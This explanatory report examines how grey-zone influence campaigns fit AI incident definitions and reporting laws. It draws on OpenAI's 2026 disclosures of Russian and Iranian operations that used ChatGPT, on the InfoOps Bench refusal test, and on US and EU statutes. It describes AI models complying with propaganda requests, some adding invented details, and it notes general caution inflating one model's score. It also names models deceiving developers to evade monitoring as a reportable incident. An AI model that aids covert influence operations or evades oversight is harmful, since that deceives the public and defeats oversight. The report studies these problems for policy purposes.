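# Grey-zone campaigns and AI incident reporting: what counts as reportable when no single act crosses a legal line

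## What the grey zone is, and what an AI incident is

The grey zone is hostile activity between states that goes beyond ordinary rivalry but stays below the level that would justify a military response. It includes disinformation, economic pressure and sabotage, usually carried out as a long series of small acts. The OECD (an organisation of mostly rich democracies) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm. The first idea comes from military strategy and the second from safety regulation, but they now overlap because people who run grey-zone campaigns use AI systems for part of the work, and governments are starting to require AI companies to report incidents.

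A hypothetical example shows where the two ideas fit together badly. A coastal country must decide whether to renew a foreign state company's lease on its main port. In January, a research institute with no office launches a website listing three fake experts, with portraits made by an image generator and CVs written by a chatbot. Through February and March, opinion pieces under the experts' names go to regional newspapers that are short of copy. Eleven are printed, with figures that are correct but selective, and a few hundred social media accounts under false names share them. In April, somebody posts a scan of a forged ministry memo, according to which the minister has promised the port to a rival bidder in return for a job. In May, parliament postpones the vote on the lease.

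Hardly any of this is clearly illegal. Most democracies let people write under invented names and let editors print slanted articles. The false accounts break the platforms' terms of service, which are contracts. The forged memo may well be a crime, but the police investigating it know only of one forgery by an unknown person. The AI company knows only of a user who asked for CVs and opinion pieces, and each newspaper knows only of one contributor. Nobody can name the day the harm happened, or even be certain that the campaign influenced parliament, which may have had its own doubts about the lease.

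### The grey zone and hybrid threats

Most definitions of the grey zone set an upper limit. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Paradoxes of the Gray Zone* (2016) describes coercive and aggressive activity "deliberately designed to remain below the threshold of conventional military conflict". The US National Intelligence Council's *Updated IC Gray Zone Lexicon* (2024), a glossary for intelligence analysts, adds a lower limit, where peaceful diplomacy, trade and contact between peoples end. It describes grey-zone activity as either breaking international norms or exploiting the lack of them.

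A hybrid threat is a coordinated mix of means used against a state, usually below the level of armed conflict. NATO's *Countering hybrid threats* lists disinformation, cyber attacks, economic pressure, irregular armed groups and regular forces among these means, some open and some covert. Many writers treat "hybrid" and "grey zone" as synonyms. *Into the Grey* (Skov, 2025), the report of a British-funded network of historians, lawyers and political scientists, uses "grey zone" for the space between peace and war and "hybrid" for the mixing of methods. By these definitions, the port campaign sits in the grey zone but is hardly hybrid, because it used only information. If the same state had also threatened the country's exports and jammed ships' navigation near the harbour, the campaign would have been both. *EU response to hybrid threats*, a European Parliament briefing by Tóthová and Engel,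 reserves "hybrid warfare" for cases that typically add conventional military force to the mix.

Scholars largely agree that grey-zone campaigns are gradual and deniable, and that the states or groups behind them try to keep each step too small to provoke retaliation. *Mastering the Gray Zone* (Mazarr, 2015) contrasts slow movement towards an objective with the search for a conclusive result in a short time. Sponsors make their campaigns deniable by hiding behind proxies or leaving their aims unclear. These features reinforce one another. A government that might react to a large act has little reason to react to any one small act, particularly when it cannot prove who was behind it, and by the time the combined effect is visible, the situation has already changed. The Cipher Brief's *Reconsidering Great Power Competition Below Armed Conflict* likewise found no single operation especially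 effective or alarming "in isolation" and drew attention to the organised campaign.

Lucas, Kleberg and Black, in evidence from the research institute RAND Europe to a British parliamentary committee, describe three thresholds that an attacker faces. The target first notices the activity at the detection threshold, first suspects a sponsor, without yet having proof, at the attribution threshold, and retaliates at the response threshold. An attacker can probe all three, and can also exploit gaps between institutions so that each ministry or agency thinks the matter is another's responsibility. The port campaign exploits similar gaps, though several of them are between private companies.

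### A disputed term

There is less agreement on whether "grey zone" is a useful name for all this. In December 2015, Adam Elkus and Mazarr argued about it on the website War on the Rocks. Elkus had called the concept muddled and old. Mazarr (2015), in *Struggle in the Gray Zone and World Order*, accepted both criticisms "only to a degree" and argued that the campaigns are real and identifiable. In this account, states that want to change the existing order, but fear escalation and depend on trade, look for subtler methods. Elkus (2015), in *Abandon All Hope, Ye Who Enter Here*, still disagreed, noting that Hitler's Germany had used propaganda and subversion to prepare its seizures of territory while staying below the threshold for French and British retaliation. Elkus added that the United States, Britain and France had used similar methods without wanting to overturn anything, and feared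 that analysts absorbed in labelling an enemy's behaviour would lose sight of the enemy's goals.

Stoker and Whiteside (2020), in *Blurred Lines*, want to drop the terms "gray zone" and "hybrid war". They argue that a state is either in an armed conflict or at peace, and that the idea of a zone between the two encourages politicians to mistake competition for war. They also object that Mazarr's version of the gray zone depends on the phrase "major war", for which they find no usable definition. One academic convention defines a major war as one with more than 50,000 deployed American troops and at least 1,000 battle deaths, which they dismiss as arbitrary.

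Others would rather refine the term. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Persistent Problems with the Gray Zone and an Old Way Forward* (2019) proposes reserving it for a moderate level of escalation. Escalation would be measured by how likely the situation is to erupt, an idea from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. The National Intelligence Council found that earlier definitions relied on undefined phrases such as "ordinary statecraft", and that analysts had applied the label to everything from nuclear weapons development to the theft of intellectual property. Its own lexicon is tighter, but whether an activity qualifies still depends on the actor, the intended effects and the norms in force. Skov thinks this flexibility makes the concept valuable. Thresholds change with time, place and political culture, so in her view no legal or temporal definition will hold.

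A compliance officer at an AI company needs a clearer definition than a historian does, because the officer has to know on a particular day whether a duty to report has begun. The dispute over whether grey-zone activity is new doesn't affect that decision, since even the critics accept that states behave this way. The unclear line between grey-zone activity and ordinary lobbying or diplomacy does affect it. A law that made "grey-zone activity" its trigger would either cover a good deal of that ordinary conduct or leave every case to somebody's judgement.

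### Four steps in international law

International law has no category called the grey zone. It broadly divides acts into four levels of increasing gravity, and how the victim may lawfully respond depends on the level.

1. An unfriendly but lawful act breaks no obligation. Expelling a diplomat is an example, and the other state may be equally unfriendly back.
2. A prohibited intervention is coercion of a state in matters that it has the right to decide for itself, such as its political system or its foreign policy. The victim may answer with countermeasures: peaceful steps that would otherwise be unlawful.
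3. A use of force is military action or comparable violence by one state against another. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids it, and forbids threatening it.
4. An armed attack is the gravest form of the use of force. It gives the victim a right of self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter, although lawyers disagree about how grave it must be and whether small attacks can add up to one.

The port campaign is mostly at the first step. It reaches the second only if deceiving a parliament counts as coercing the state, which is doubtful. National criminal law applies separately, so a forger or an arsonist commits a crime regardless of how international law treats the state that paid for it.

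### A mostly lawful pattern

The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, proposed the term "foreign information manipulation and interference" (FIMI) in a 2021 paper of the same name, to replace "disinformation" for the activities of foreign actors. Its working definition describes FIMI as "a mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour" that threatens, or could damage, values, procedures and political processes. The behaviour is manipulative, intentional and coordinated, and may be carried out by states, non-state actors or their proxies. Its methods include false content, fake accounts, forged letters and the harassment of critics. The EEAS's fourth annual report on these threats (2026) kept the definition almost word for word.

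Intent is hard to prove, but the EEAS reasoned in 2021 that repetition also helps to establish it when an actor uses several techniques together. One opinion piece under a false name might be a prank, or the work of an academic who wants privacy. Eleven pieces by three people who do not exist, followed by a forged memo on the same subject, are much harder to explain innocently. Anyone who assesses the acts one at a time therefore misses some of the evidence about each of them.

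The 2026 report also distinguishes a FIMI incident from a campaign. An incident is an action that one or more actors carry out in pursuit of specific objectives and with intent to deceive. A campaign is a coherent set of incidents over time, with a unified objective, against one or more targets. Analysts can also group activity by a shared digital footprint of tools, techniques and resources. They presume that one actor is behind it, even when they do not know who.

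In 2025 the EEAS recorded 540 incidents with about 43,000 pieces of content, or roughly 80 per incident. Of these incidents, 147 (27%) involved AI tools, up from 41 the year before. The EEAS attributed 29% of the incidents to Russia and 6% to China. It did not attribute the other 65%, though they showed signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese networks. The sample is selective, with 88% of the content found on the platform X, partly because researchers can get data from it more easily than from its competitors.

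### What counts as an AI incident

The OECD's vocabulary starts from harm. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, built it after a review of more than 30 standards, laws and frameworks. Their AI incident is an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which an AI system, through its development, use or malfunction, leads directly or indirectly to one of four kinds of harm:

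- injury or damage to people's health, including their mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

Deliberate misuse counts as use. The related terms vary the severity of the harm, or replace actual harm with the prospect of it.

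| Term | What it requires |
|---|---|
| AI incident | Actual harm of one of the four kinds |
| Serious AI incident | A death, or serious harm of one of the four kinds; disruption of infrastructure must be irreversible as well as serious |
| AI disaster | A serious AI incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its own capacity to cope |
| AI hazard | No harm yet, but a plausible path to an AI incident; near misses belong here |
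| Serious AI hazard | A plausible path to a serious AI incident or an AI disaster |

This scheme can cover grey-zone campaigns. Perset and Aranda place disinformation under the third kind of harm, to the extent that it breaches fundamental rights. They place damage to democratic processes under critical infrastructure in countries that classify elections that way, and under harm to communities elsewhere. They also foresaw that smaller AI incidents could together lead to a serious one, and the words "series of events" are there to allow for this.

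The OECD's definitions allow an incident to be a series of events, despite the usual complaint that incident definitions cover only single ones. But they include no aggregation rule, which would let several events, each too small to matter alone, be assessed as one. Such a rule would need a linking factor (such as a common author or purpose), a time window, and someone with authority to decide. The note on accumulation concerns smaller *incidents*, each of which has already done some harm, whereas most of the acts in the port campaign did no identifiable harm.

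One reader of the definitions could therefore treat the whole port campaign as a single incident that harmed a community. Another could count only the memo that damaged a minister's reputation as an incident. A third could call the campaign a hazard from January onwards. The third reading is probably the safest, but hazards include any AI-related risk that could lead to an incident, as well as elements of a system's design, training and operating context. A duty to report all of these would overwhelm the authority that received the reports.

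The word "incident" can also mislead, because the EEAS and the OECD define it differently. The EEAS counts an act as an incident if it was intended to deceive, whether or not it caused harm, while the OECD requires harm but not intent. The EEAS reports that much of the AI-generated material it found in 2025 was of low quality and attracted little engagement from real users. An official who tested each of those 147 incidents for harm might set most of them aside, and would then have no record of the growth from 41 to 147.

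Reporting forms can reinforce the habit of looking at events one at a time. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) collected 88 possible items of information about incidents, AI systems and faulty products and reduced them to 29, seven of them mandatory. The first group in the collection covers details such as the date, title and description of each incident. These details suit a single event, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, better than a campaign that ran from January to May. Any legal duty on companies to report comes from statutes, which mostly require serious harm, rather than from the OECD's definitions.

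### Reporting, warning and responding

People who argue about how bad a campaign must be before "something is done" often treat three decisions as one, though each requires different evidence and has different consequences if it is wrong.

The reporting threshold is the point at which a person or company that knows of an event must tell an authority. It can be low because the reporter doesn't have to know who was responsible, the authority can keep the report confidential while it looks for similar ones, and a mistaken report wastes only some staff time. Thousands of mistaken reports, however, would make the few important ones hard to find.

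The warning threshold is the point at which an authority tells the public. A mistake is more serious here. A warning about the forged memo brings it to people who had never seen it, and during an election it may look like help for one side. Yet an authority can warn the public before any harm occurs. Lucas and colleagues recall that Britain and the United States announced in advance that Russia intended to stage "false flag" attacks in Ukraine, made to look like somebody else's work.

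The response threshold is the point at which a state acts against whoever is behind a campaign. It normally depends on attribution, which is a finding, with a stated degree of confidence, that a particular actor was responsible. Responses range widely. Since October 2024 the EU has had a sanctions regime for Russia's destabilising activities, which applies to 79 people and 20 entities by Tóthová and Engel's count. At the most severe end, NATO has stated since 2016 that hybrid actions could lead it to invoke Article 5, its collective defence clause. RAND's *Response Options for Coercive Aggression Below the Threshold of Major War* advises the United States to deter a small number of aggressive acts with explicit threats, discourage a wider range of moderate ones over time, and tolerate those that persist while building resilience.

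A government may sensibly decide to tolerate a campaign and still want reports of it. In the port example, an AI company that noticed in January that one customer was inventing three experts could have reported it four months before parliament postponed the vote. At that point there was nothing to warn the public about, and no one had identified a state as the author of the campaign.

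## Two influence operations that used ChatGPT, October 2026

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, an account of two real campaigns that worked rather like the one over the port. One was a Russian operation in Latin America, which OpenAI named Dark Clark, and the other was an Iranian operation it named Bogus Bylines. Both were influence operations, which are deceptive attempts to shape opinion or political outcomes while hiding who is behind them. Both relied on a "false front", a person or organisation that seems independent but isn't. OpenAI banned the accounts and, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), shared information on both cases with the authorities.

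### Dark Clark

The Russian operators mostly wrote to ChatGPT in Russian. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, so they hid their location with VPNs. They mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and some of their work seemed intended to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

The Russian operators used a front called the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and the region's relations with India (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). They ran it through an invented person called Mia Clark. Under that name, they hired researchers in the region, paid their salaries and directed their work (Lautman, 2026, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*). OpenAI identified more than 60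 articles from the centre, many of them original research, and concluded that the researchers did not know they were working for Russians.

The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior whom OpenAI could not identify, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to make campaign material. They also used it for translation and editing. *OpenAI 揭發俄羅斯伊朗假記者 AI 虛假身分滲透西方媒體* (何, 2026) reports that they used it for questions of pay and hiring too. A minority of the work was forgery. The operators had ChatGPT write documents that were meant to look leaked, as well as the words for faked audio clips, and some of this material later appeared on the internet. Some of the claims attracted so much attention that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them.

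The most successful episode began in Peru in May 2026. By their own account, the operators set up an email address that purported to belong to Lima's education authority and told schools to hold events about Ukraine. The events were to feature Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist of the Second World War era whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. Some schools apparently obeyed and sent back photographs. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Peruvian outlet Extra reported that one such event took place. A Polish news site then wrote about it, and in response a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera from entry.

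OpenAI did not name the organisation responsible, but it saw possible links to Politology, a Russian network that grew out of the operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. The operators had repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and Wagner. They had also claimed credit for work that others had already linked to Politology, including a made-up story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. Those claims are weaker evidence than they seem, because OpenAI also caught the operators taking credit for events they had nothing to do with. Staff who exaggerate to please a superior might well claim another team's work.

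### Bogus Bylines

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, supposedly from Western countries, and offered editors articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI counted almost 100 articles across roughly a dozen outlets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The articles dated from July 2025 to October 2026 and became more frequent after war broke out between the two countries in 2026. One of the seven, "Ervin B. Hoskins", claimed to be an American freelance writer, but the transparency information on his Instagram account placed it in Iran.

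The operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles in English, draft pitches to editors and write internal reports. They also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes or replies. The articles did better because real publications distributed them. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers. NPR, citing NBC News, reported that the London-based Middle East Monitor ran at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors. The American site Daily Kos carried Hoskins only in its community section, where anyone can post without review.

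OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a commercial firm running a campaign for hire, but could not identify the firm. It had reached a similar view of an earlier Russian operation, which had also used OpenAI's tools to make advertisements for unlicensed online gambling (OpenAI, 2025). Contractors make it harder to count acts together, since one firm may use the same accounts to run unrelated campaigns for several customers, with no common purpose behind them.

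How much AI contributed is debatable. OpenAI found that both operations closely resembled complex ones from before the AI age, except that AI made some of the work easier. That seems right for Dark Clark. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that ChatGPT did more than save the Iranians work. It gave them prose that read authentically enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which he thought they would have struggled to produce a few years earlier. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, was more sceptical in an earlier report by Michigan Public (2024). He argued that AI increased volume and improved translation but did not solve the main problem, distribution. Fluent pitches to editors do help with distribution.

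### The acts one at a time

The laws of half a dozen countries could apply to these campaigns, so the following sorting is approximate.

| Operation | Act | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Clark | Using ChatGPT from Russia through a VPN | Breaks OpenAI's rules |
| Dark Clark | Hiring researchers under a false name | Unclear; may breach employment, tax or fraud law |
| Dark Clark | Publishing the researchers' articles | Ordinary speech |
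| Dark Clark | Emailing schools in the name of an education authority | Probably a crime |
| Dark Clark | Circulating forged documents and fake audio | Breaks most platforms' rules; sometimes also forgery or defamation |
| Dark Clark | Spreading TikTok videos that falsely accused Ecuador's government of recruiting citizens to fight for Ukraine | Breaks the platform's rules; a crime only in some countries |
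| Bogus Bylines | Offering editors articles under invented names | Usually lawful; breaks some outlets' rules |
| Bogus Bylines | Publishing opinionated articles about the war | Ordinary speech |
| Bogus Bylines | Posting batches of generated comments | Probably breaks platforms' rules |
| Both | Writing progress reports with ChatGPT | Ordinary office work, apart from its purpose |

The people the operators deceived broke no law either. The schools followed what looked like an official instruction, the newspapers reported a real event, and the Polish politician expressed an opinion about it. The operators did break private rules, but those rules belong to different companies. OpenAI can enforce its ban on Russian users, TikTok can remove a false video, and Daily Kos can apply its rule against impersonation, but none of them has any reason to learn about the others' cases.

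The impersonation of the education authority is the exception, because Peruvian police could have investigated it as a crime in its own right. But they would have been looking for whoever sent the emails to schools in Lima, and would have had no particular reason to watch the Polish press.

### Seeing them together

The route from Lima to the European Parliament becomes visible first. A reader in Poland saw a foreign news story about Peruvian pupils and Bandera, and could have checked that the event took place. Only someone who also knew about the emails could tell that Russians had arranged it to produce the story.

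The significance of the research centre's articles similarly depends on the rest of the operation. Honest work on relations between India and Latin America does no evident harm and has little to do with Ukraine. But the articles gave the operators an institution with a publication record and a local staff, which could have lent credibility to something else later. Until the rest of the operation came to light, nobody could have called that harm in the OECD's sense, and even "hazard" might have been too strong.

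Looking at the Iranian operation as a whole mainly reveals its scale. An editor who takes a few pieces from each of four freelance writers appears to have four contributors. If all four turn out to be one operation, the editor has published at least 21 articles from a single hidden source during a war.

OpenAI could make these connections because the operators used ChatGPT for their paperwork. The shared accounts tied the acts to one group of people, and the internal reports described what the group thought it was doing. This way of linking acts is unusual. It is also unreliable, because counting every act in the reports as part of Dark Clark would have included events that the operators merely boasted about. OpenAI therefore looked for outside confirmation and found matching stories about the school events in the Peruvian and Polish press.

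The Peruvian hoax is also hard to classify under rules about AI. OpenAI learnt of it from a report that the operators had written for their superiors with ChatGPT, but using ChatGPT to describe the hoax did not cause it. If people wrote and sent the emails without AI help, the most consequential act in an "AI-enabled" operation was hardly an AI incident. OpenAI was still best placed to discover it, and a duty that covers only harm caused by an AI system would miss information of this kind.

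### How far the campaigns reached

OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020, before he joined the company. The scale has six categories, based on whether an operation's messages have spread beyond the accounts and communities where the operators planted them, and who has picked them up.

| Category | How far the operation has spread | OpenAI's rating in October 2026 |
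|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms with no spread beyond the first community on each | Iranian comments |
| 3 | Several platforms, with spread among real users | |
| 4 | Pick-up by established media outside social media | Iranian articles |
| 5 | Amplification by politicians, celebrities or other prominent people | Dark Clark |
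| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | |

Dark Clark was the first operation OpenAI had placed in Category 5. The rating depends on the Polish politician's response, and an entry ban would presumably have raised it to Category 6. It makes more sense to judge the reaction to the story than the school events, which were arguably "concrete action" already but were part of how the operators built the story.

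An advantage of the scale is that outsiders can check much of what goes into it. An analyst can check whether a politician responded, for example, without having to measure changes in public opinion. But the scale rates an operation by the furthest point it reached, so one remark by one politician puts Dark Clark in Category 5 even if nearly everything else the operators did went unnoticed. A high category also doesn't mean that anybody changed their mind. The Polish politician's party was already unfriendly to admirers of Bandera, and OpenAI wrote that the hoax "fed on" existing tensions as well as feeding them.

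The Iranian case shows why it helps to rate parts of an operation separately when deciding what to report. The same people, using the same tool, got almost nowhere with comments on social media and a good deal further with articles that went through editors. In a single rating for the whole operation, the articles would have hidden the failure of the comments.

### The Burke Institute

Six weeks earlier, on 25 August, OpenAI had exposed a different Russian front with a smaller audience. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) covers the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with a street address in Israel. Its website dated from February 2025 and listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI examined 36 articles that the site linked to its experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet.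 The site credited one of these, an article on migration from the Migration Policy Institute in Washington, to an Australian professor of food science.

The site's most original product was a "sovereignty index", which overrated Russia and underrated Western countries. The operators used ChatGPT for posts and replies promoting the site on five platforms, for German-language posts on a Telegram channel hostile to Ukraine and the German government, and for the logos of a dozen such channels. ChatGPT did not write the index reports or the site's articles. The operators told it to remove any linguistic trace of Russian. They took less care with the website, where an article called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for traffic light.

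Most of the posts had few views, though the Telegram channels generally had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of Category 3. It considered the audience less important than the infrastructure, an institute that looked credible enough at first sight to be useful later. Some real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, but OpenAI could not establish how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

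The Burke Institute and the Social Research Center, both Russian fronts, gained credibility in opposite ways. The Burke Institute stole finished work and famous names, so an outsider could expose it by searching for the original articles or asking the supposed experts. The Social Research Center paid people to do real research, so its articles would have passed both checks. It deceived readers and staff about who was paying, which neither group could see. OpenAI called it the most complex attempt to run a front identity that it had disrupted. A reporting rule based on false or stolen content would catch the Burke Institute but miss this more sophisticated operation.

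### Whether models refuse

If AI models reliably refused to help, developers would have fewer operations to report. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models from eight companies on claims that Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-linked outlets were spreading. Its system collects about a million articles and posts a week, extracts claims that would do serious harm if many people believed them, removes those that a fact-checking model has found to be true, and samples 50. For each claim, every model then receives four requests for social media material, ranging from a plain request to more manipulative ones.

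A separate model judged the answers. It agreed with human judges 92.3% of the time on whether a model had complied, meaning it had repeated the claim at full strength or made it worse. The "integrity" score is the share of answers that did neither, and it ranged from 9.3% for Mistral's Ministral 14B to 91.0% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Model size did not explain the differences. The three Ministral models made the claim worse in more than 62% of their answers, often with invented details. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never made a claim worse, but it repeated the claim at full strength in 44.5% of answers and toned it down in another 35.4%.

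A model can score well simply by avoiding politics. To test for this, Quelle and colleagues repeated the exercise with 50 harmless political facts and 50 well-supported statements critical of China. The table gives the percentage of answers in which selected models complied.

| Model | Claims from state campaigns | Harmless political facts | Facts critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 9 | 70 | 55 |
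| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 13 | 70 | 83 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 25 | 88 | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 44 | 95 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (DeepSeek) | 67 | 96 | 18 |
| Ministral 14B (Mistral) | 91 | 96 | 98 |

Haiku's high score partly reflects general caution, and Kimi's partly reflects a filter on Chinese politics that Moonshot applies before the model answers. The Ministral models hardly distinguished between propaganda and plain fact. All the requests were in English, and Quelle and colleagues expect compliance to be higher in other languages. They measured how readily a model produces the material, not whether the material persuades anyone.

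Their test also covers only a small part of what the operators in the October cases wanted from ChatGPT. A request to tidy up a quarterly report or discuss a researcher's salary need not contain any claim from a state campaign. Thousands of honest writers also use such help to polish opinion articles about wars. A model that judged each request separately would have good reason to help with nearly all of them. Developers are more likely to recognise an operation by watching what a group of accounts does over weeks, which is itself a form of aggregation.

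### Are small operations worth reporting?

One objection to reporting these operations is that most of them fail. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) found that the company's services had not significantly increased the audience of any operation it had stopped. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers it an open question whether they influence public opinion. Publicity can also do harm. Frequent alarming reports may persuade voters that foreign agents are behind every view they dislike, and an operator might welcome the attention as a way to impress a boss. These harms weigh against public warnings but hardly apply to confidential reports.

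The best reply to the objection is that a small operation in one company's records may be part of a larger one in another's. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed an influence operation that had used its models. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), that disclosure revealed that the same actor was behind "A2Z", an operation OpenAI had disrupted the year before. Neither company could have seen from its own accounts that the operators had moved from one model to another. The Burke case grew in a similar way within one company, as OpenAI started with some promotional posts and ended up finding the fake institute.

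Publication also lets people check what the developer cannot. About a week after the Burke disclosure, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reported that the institute had listed at least three of the Council's current or former experts, none of whom had ever heard of it. In the Iranian case, OpenAI did not name the publications, but reporters identified some of them within a day or so, and Middle East Monitor took down the invented authors' pages. These examples show that disclosure helps others find connected material, but not that it stops the operators, who can open new accounts or switch to another model.

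An audience threshold would also trigger reporting too late. When the operators emailed the schools in May 2026, that part of Dark Clark had no public audience. It qualified for Category 5 only after a politician had reacted, when the story had already had its effect. The first Iranian article appeared about fifteen months before OpenAI's report. Reach is a sensible basis for deciding how urgently to respond, but reach at the start of an operation is a weak guide to how the operation will end.

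### What the company chooses to publish

These reports are voluntary, so OpenAI decides which operations to describe, when, and in how much detail. Its account of the Burke website describes the site as of 17 July, more than five weeks before publication. OpenAI may have had good reasons to wait, such as tracing the operators to other accounts. But outsiders cannot tell from these reports whether the delay was necessary, or how many other cases the company closed without publishing anything.

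OpenAI also assigns its own impact ratings, and much of the evidence comes from conversations that only its staff can read. Its interests may affect which cases it publishes. One of the China-linked campaigns exposed in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) had targeted OpenAI itself and showed no meaningful breakout. A count of published cases is therefore a poor measure of how common such operations are. The findings are not necessarily false, and the published screenshots and press articles allow some checking.

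OpenAI found that, among the 30 covert influence operations it has exposed in two and a half years, those that got material into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. This is plausible, and the two halves of the Iranian operation support it, but the same caution applies. The sample includes only operators who used OpenAI's products, whom its investigators caught and whom it chose to write about. Linvill's remark that the Russians' use of AI to save work "helped get them caught" suggests that the sample misses more careful operators, who could write their own reports or run a model with downloadable weights on their own computers, where no developer would see their prompts.

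A company that finds an influence operation can publish its findings, tell the authorities privately, or close the accounts and say nothing. In October 2026, OpenAI published its findings and also told the authorities privately. Unless a law required a report, it could have closed the accounts and said nothing.

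## What AI incident laws require developers to report

Several laws now require AI developers to report certain incidents, but probably none of them required OpenAI to report Dark Clark or Bogus Bylines. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had adopted such requirements for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws, and three US federal agencies have published voluntary guidance. Legislators were mostly thinking of disasters and models that escape human control. In an influence campaign, the model does what its user asks and the harm is small or hard to locate, so the campaign tends to fall outside the rules for several reasons.

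### Three state laws with one definition

California's SB 53 is already in force. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* take effect on 1 January 2027. All three apply to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline |
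|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after the developer discovers the incident |
| RAISE Act (New York) | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has enough facts to believe, that an incident has occurred |
| Illinois act | The state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General | 72 hours after the developer has enough facts to believe that an incident has occurred |

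If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. For an ordinary report, SB 53, in the copy published by the legal database Counsel Stack, requires little more than the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a plain description. Reports are exempt from public records laws. Members of the public may also file them, so a newspaper editor who discovered that three contributors did not exist could in principle report it to the same office.

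Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, risk a civil penalty if they fail to report. In New York and Illinois, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The three laws share a definition of the "critical safety incident" that a developer must report. It covers four situations:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
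2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic risk" has a definition of its own, which Counsel Stack also reproduces. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, through "a single incident". The model must also be doing one of three things in that incident:

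- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

### The EU AI Act after the Omnibus

The EU's threshold is lower. Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, which DLA Piper (2025) quote, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

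- a death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that are intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A single death is enough to meet the definition. The clause on fundamental rights has no counterpart in the American laws and, unlike the clauses around it, does not contain the word "serious". DLA Piper report that companies have widely criticised the definition's vague terms.

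Article 55 applies this definition to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Their providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). This duty took effect in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine these providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models sets specific deadlines. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* (2026), signatories such as OpenAI have five days to report cybersecurity breaches and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

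Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers. Their providers normally report to a national market surveillance authority. *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting* lists a general deadline of 15 days, shortened to ten for a death and two for widespread infringements and the most serious incidents. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* explains that some providers have had to report directly to the AI Office since this summer.

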